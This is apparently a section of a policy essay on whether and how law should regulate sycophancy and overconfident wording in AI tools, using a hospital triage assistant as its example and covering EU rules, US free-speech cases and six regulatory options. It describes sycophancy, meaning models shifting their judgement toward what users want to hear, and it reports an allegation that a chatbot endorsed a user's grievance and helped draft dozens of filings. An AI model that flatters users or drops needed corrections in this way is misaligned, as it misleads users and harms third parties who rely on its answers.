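A narrower duty for professional tools would be easier to enforce. As Wachter and colleagues point out, medical websites and medical professionals are both regulated to some extent, but a language model that advises clinicians fits neither category. Hospitals also learn what was wrong with many of their patients, so a regulator could check the model's answers against those findings.

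### Proposals on sycophancy

A legislator has to define sycophancy before banning it. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers have measured it in very different ways, including agreement with false claims, support for users' political views and failure to question how users describe a situation.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy. The user gives a cue that invites agreement, the answer moves towards it, and the answer loses independent judgement or omits a needed correction as a result. The answer does not have to be false. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement don't count by themselves, so a rule based on this definition would not cover the praise in the chatty warfarin message.

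Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* makes a similar distinction for legal advice. A system may fit its explanation to the user's facts, or apply the law to them. It becomes sycophantic when it changes its assessment because of the conclusion the user wants.

A regulator could test for this by giving the triage assistant the same patient's details twice, once with a comment from the nurse, and checking whether the suggested urgency changes. The comment would need to be one that should make no difference, such as "I'd love to send her to the waiting room", which contains no medical information. "Looks like reflux to me" would be less suitable because it is partly evidence. The nurse can see the patient and the assistant can't, so some movement towards the nurse's view is reasonable.

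Other proposals would use existing law or disclosure. The Leaflet's *Understanding Sycophantic AI systems* asks regulators and courts to decide whether flattery by design is legally a form of deception. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions to put to companies, such as whether they have checked their training data for cases that reward a chatbot for agreeing. That question suits a disclosure rule because, unlike "Is your model sycophantic?", it has a factual answer.

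Sycophancy can also hurt people who never used the system. The Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now* describes an insurer's lawsuit over a woman who had settled a disability claim and then asked a chatbot whether her lawyer had been gaslighting her. According to the insurer, the chatbot said yes and helped her draft motions, which led to 74 filings and roughly $300,000 in costs. If these allegations are true, the insurer, like the patient in triage, was harmed because someone else believed the system's answer.

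### Will reviewers discount good advice?

Laux and Ruschemeier raise the objection that regulation could over-correct. If the law penalises providers only when reviewers trust an AI too much, providers have a reason to design systems that reviewers trust too little. Reviewers could then become systematically biased against the AI's answers instead of in favour of them.

They suggest that the EU may have accepted this risk to keep decisions in human hands. That choice makes sense for a loan application, where the officer can reconsider. It makes less sense in triage, because a nurse who wrongly rejects an "urgent" label leaves a sick person waiting.

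Some invented numbers show how much depends on where the doubts appear. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients need urgent care, and the assistant correctly labels 90 of them and misses 10:

| Wording | Missed patients the nurses catch | Right "urgent" labels the nurses reject | Urgent patients left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubts shown | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 9 |
| Doubts on every suggestion | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 13 |
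| Doubts only on "can wait" | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 6 |

Adding doubts to every suggestion lets the nurses catch twice as many of the assistant's misses, but it halves neither danger and makes the total danger worse. Adding doubts only to "can wait" suggestions helps, but the nurses will also move some healthy people up the queue and delay everyone else.

The risk of over-correction is still a poor reason to leave wording unregulated, because current wording also causes some mix of over-reliance and under-reliance that usually nobody has measured.

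### Will reviewers stop noticing hedges?

A nurse who sees "this may be wrong" 80 times in a shift will probably stop reading it. Wachter and colleagues describe current chatbot disclaimers as easily missed.

Limiting hedges to cases where they mean something, as is usually proposed, can leave more errors without a warning. Suppose an assistant gives a nurse 1,000 suggestions, 50 of which are wrong. If it hedges 500 suggestions, including 40 of the wrong ones, the nurse has to check 12 or 13 hedged suggestions on average to find each error. If it hedges only 100, including 30 of the wrong ones, the nurse finds an error every three or four checks, but the number of unhedged errors rises from 10 to 20. Those errors may also be more dangerous than before, because the nurse has learned that unhedged suggestions are usually safe.

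A rule that only required hedging would push providers towards the 500. A better rule would limit both how often hedges appear and how many errors they miss. Nobody seems to know where to set the limits, because that depends on how many false warnings nurses tolerate before they ignore the real ones. A hospital could find out by following the same nurses for several months.

### Different tasks and changing technology

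A radiologist with ten minutes may want the full range of possible diagnoses, while a triage nurse needs one suggestion and the main reason to doubt it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that prescribing the same measures for every use risks missing important context. This is a strong objection to a single rule for all AI systems, but a weaker one to rules for particular uses. The users of a triage tool, for example, share a task, a setting and roughly the same training.

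General-purpose models are harder to regulate because the same chatbot may help a nurse, a novelist and a teenager doing homework, and its provider may not know which of them is asking. The duty would then more sensibly apply to whoever turns the model into a triage product.

One objection is that technology changes, so a list of approved phrases could be out of date before it takes effect. Nurses might soon hear spoken advice, where a confident voice could matter more than the word "clearly". Standards that refer to current research, as Laux and Ruschemeier propose, would leave providers to guess which of several conflicting experiments to follow. A requirement about results avoids that problem because it can stay the same while the wording changes.

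There is also some evidence that legislators have time to wait for better research. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no substantial trend towards more sycophantic models over time in its ratings of flattery and agreement.

### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government control of speech. A government that can stop an AI system from sounding sure about reflux might also try to do the same for a disputed public policy.

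Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs for two reasons. People have a right to receive information whatever its source, and companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's objectives and build its guardrails. The second reason would cover a company that deliberately gives its model an assured voice, but it is less convincing where overconfidence is an accident of training.

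US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case and said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE, a free-speech group, called this approach "unduly narrow and dismissive". The family then settled, and the judge dismissed the case, as Mealey's reported in *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026).

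#### Professional advice after *Chiles v. Salazar*

The most important recent ruling, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), is about a human professional. Colorado banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the ban. The US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in her favour on 31 March 2026.

The Court held that the law, as applied to her conversations, discriminated by viewpoint because it allowed a counsellor to support a client's gender transition but not to help a client who wanted to avoid one. The lower courts had applied too lenient a test, so the Court reversed their decision and sent the case back. It also rejected the idea that speech loses protection because a state calls it "treatment" or because the speaker has a licence.

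NetChoice, a technology industry group, reads the ruling as also blocking laws that bar AI systems from making certain recommendations and label the ban a rule on "business conduct". That reading may be right, but the case concerned a person's speech and a law that favoured one side of a public controversy. A ban on unsupported certainty would depend on the content of speech but wouldn't favour a viewpoint, because it would apply equally to "clearly reflux" and "clearly a heart attack".

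Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law on what health professionals say would raise "a different and more difficult question" and might not need the strictest review. A wording rule for hospitals could therefore plausibly be defended, but it might still be struck down, because the majority repeated that content-based laws normally face *strict scrutiny*. Under that test, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states have long regulated medical care even when it consists of speech.

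The majority treated malpractice claims differently, because a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves more room for speech. A critic writing for SCOTUSblog asks whether a state could then even ban therapists in advance from advising suicide. For AI systems, the majority's treatment of malpractice favours liability over rules on wording. But AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that protecting chatbot output as speech would probably defeat most injury claims, including negligence.

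#### Making companies disclose facts

Disclosure rules have better prospects. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts apply when a law compels a company to publish something:

- Strict scrutiny is the default, and few laws survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.
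- *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It covers purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested these standards by challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Bernal classed the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public compare products, but chose intermediate scrutiny over the lenient test and warned that xAI might still win. The appeal was pending in June 2026.

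A duty to publish calibration results looks similar, since the results would help hospitals compare products. The provider's best objection would be that the test was unfair and the figure therefore controversial. Courts have struck down required cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. A law should therefore require a statement such as "right in 82 of 100 test cases labelled 90% sure", without an official label such as "overconfident".

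#### Design and wording

Courts may be more tolerant of rules on design. In August 2026, Davila refused to block California's limits on the personalised feeds that social media companies show to minors (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group that supported the limits in court, says the judge agreed that features which maximise engagement regardless of content are not expressive. Similar reasoning might cover a green "accept" button three times the size of "reject". It would be harder to apply to the word "clearly", which is part of a message.

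These problems arise mainly in the US. EU law protects the freedom to conduct a business, but Wachter and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible". The court might well also let regulators forbid unsupported reassurance from AI systems in hospitals. Even in the US, a public hospital could ask for cautious wording in its purchasing contract.

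### Six options for the triage assistant

| Option | Who must do what | What would show a breach | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Provider and hospital follow existing law | Proof that oversight was not effective | Add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual |
| Disclosure of calibration results | Provider publishes how often suggestions at each confidence level are right | Missing results, or a repeat test that contradicts them | Test on easy patients |
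| Required display of uncertainty | Provider shows the chance of error beside each suggestion | Logged screens without a figure, or with inaccurate ones | Show the same average figure every time |
| Ban on unsupported certainty | Provider allows "clearly" only where such suggestions are nearly always right | Too many errors in a sample of them | Delete the word and keep the command |
| Performance test of nurse and assistant together | Provider and hospital show that nurses catch enough of its errors and accept enough of its right suggestions | A failed trial, or no new trial after a major update | Plant obvious errors, or recruit unusually careful nurses |
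| Liability after harm | Whoever caused the injury compensates the patient | Medical records, the logged message and expert evidence | Use contracts and disclaimers to blame the nurse |

There is a reasonable case for **leaving the law alone**. On a broad reading, Article 14 already requires a provider to fix wording that makes oversight ineffective, and a second rule might only add paperwork. Companies also act voluntarily. Georgetown Law (2025) describes OpenAI's plan to define harmful responses, measure them, check the approach with experts, reduce the risks and keep measuring, but says the plan leaves many questions open. But no court has adopted the broad reading, and a company can drop a voluntary plan at any time.

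Disclosure is inexpensive and would probably survive a legal challenge. With published accuracy figures, the hospital's purchasing team could reject an assistant whose "90% sure" suggestions are right only 70% of the time. The nurse would never see those figures, though, so disclosure works only if it changes what hospitals buy. The figures also need to come from tests on emergency patients, not exam questions.

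**A required display** reaches the nurse directly. The message about the woman with chest pain might become:

> Probably acid reflux, but about 1 in 15 patients with these symptoms needed urgent care. No heart tracing on file.

This tells the nurse what could be wrong and what to do about it. A heart tracing takes a few minutes. But nurses will soon learn to skip the figure unless it is accurate and varies between patients.

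**A ban on unsupported certainty** is the easiest option to explain but also the easiest to evade. Suppose the rule allows "clearly" only if at least 98% of the suggestions containing it are right. An inspector could draw 400 of these suggestions from the log and expect no more than about eight errors. A system that only just met the standard would produce 14 or more errors in about 3% of such samples, so that many would be good evidence of a breach. The provider could evade the rule by omitting "clearly" and printing "Acid reflux. Can wait.", which sounds just as certain. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat every unqualified suggestion as a claim of certainty, which would turn the ban into a calibration rule for the whole product.

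**The performance test** comes closest to the purpose of an oversight law. It lets providers choose any wording that works, so it suits different tasks and new technology best. That freedom should also make it easier to defend under the First Amendment.

Its main drawback is the number of patients it needs. Detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 15% would take 680 urgent patients per group. If one patient in ten is urgent, that means 6,800 arrivals per group, so most tests would have to use simulated patients.

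The regulator would also need separate results for the wrong suggestions, because a very accurate assistant could raise the overall score even if the nurses approved everything it suggested.

**Liability** requires no advance rule and focuses on cases where somebody was hurt. Most careless speech causes no physical injury, but wording that leads a nurse to miss a heart attack does, and the law already recognises that kind of harm. Liability is still a poor way to police wording, because it is almost impossible to prove that a particular word influenced the nurse.

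Suppose an experiment shows that 80% of nurses miss a heart attack when the assistant's wrong suggestion includes the word "clearly", and 70% miss it when the wording is cautious. Of every 80 nurses misled by the first message, about ten would have caught the error with the second, so the chance that the wording made the difference for any one of them is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. A US civil claim normally has to be more likely true than not, so a patient could win on this evidence alone only if the word more than doubled the number of misses. The patient would do better to sue over the wrong suggestion. Liability could therefore lead providers to improve accuracy but give them almost no reason to change tone.

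For a tool as dangerous as this one, the best choice is probably to require published calibration results and a performance test in simulated cases. Regulators could then require a display if the test showed that it helped. None of this would be worth the effort for a tool that drafts meeting notes.

Whether communication style should be regulated depends on facts that nobody has yet established. If experienced nurses ignore the assistant's tone and look only at the patient, the performance test will show no difference between wordings, and regulators should spend the money on shortening queues instead. If nurses respond to stated confidence as strongly as lay readers do, and still do so after a year of use, it becomes much harder to defend letting the provider decide when the assistant uses words like "clearly".
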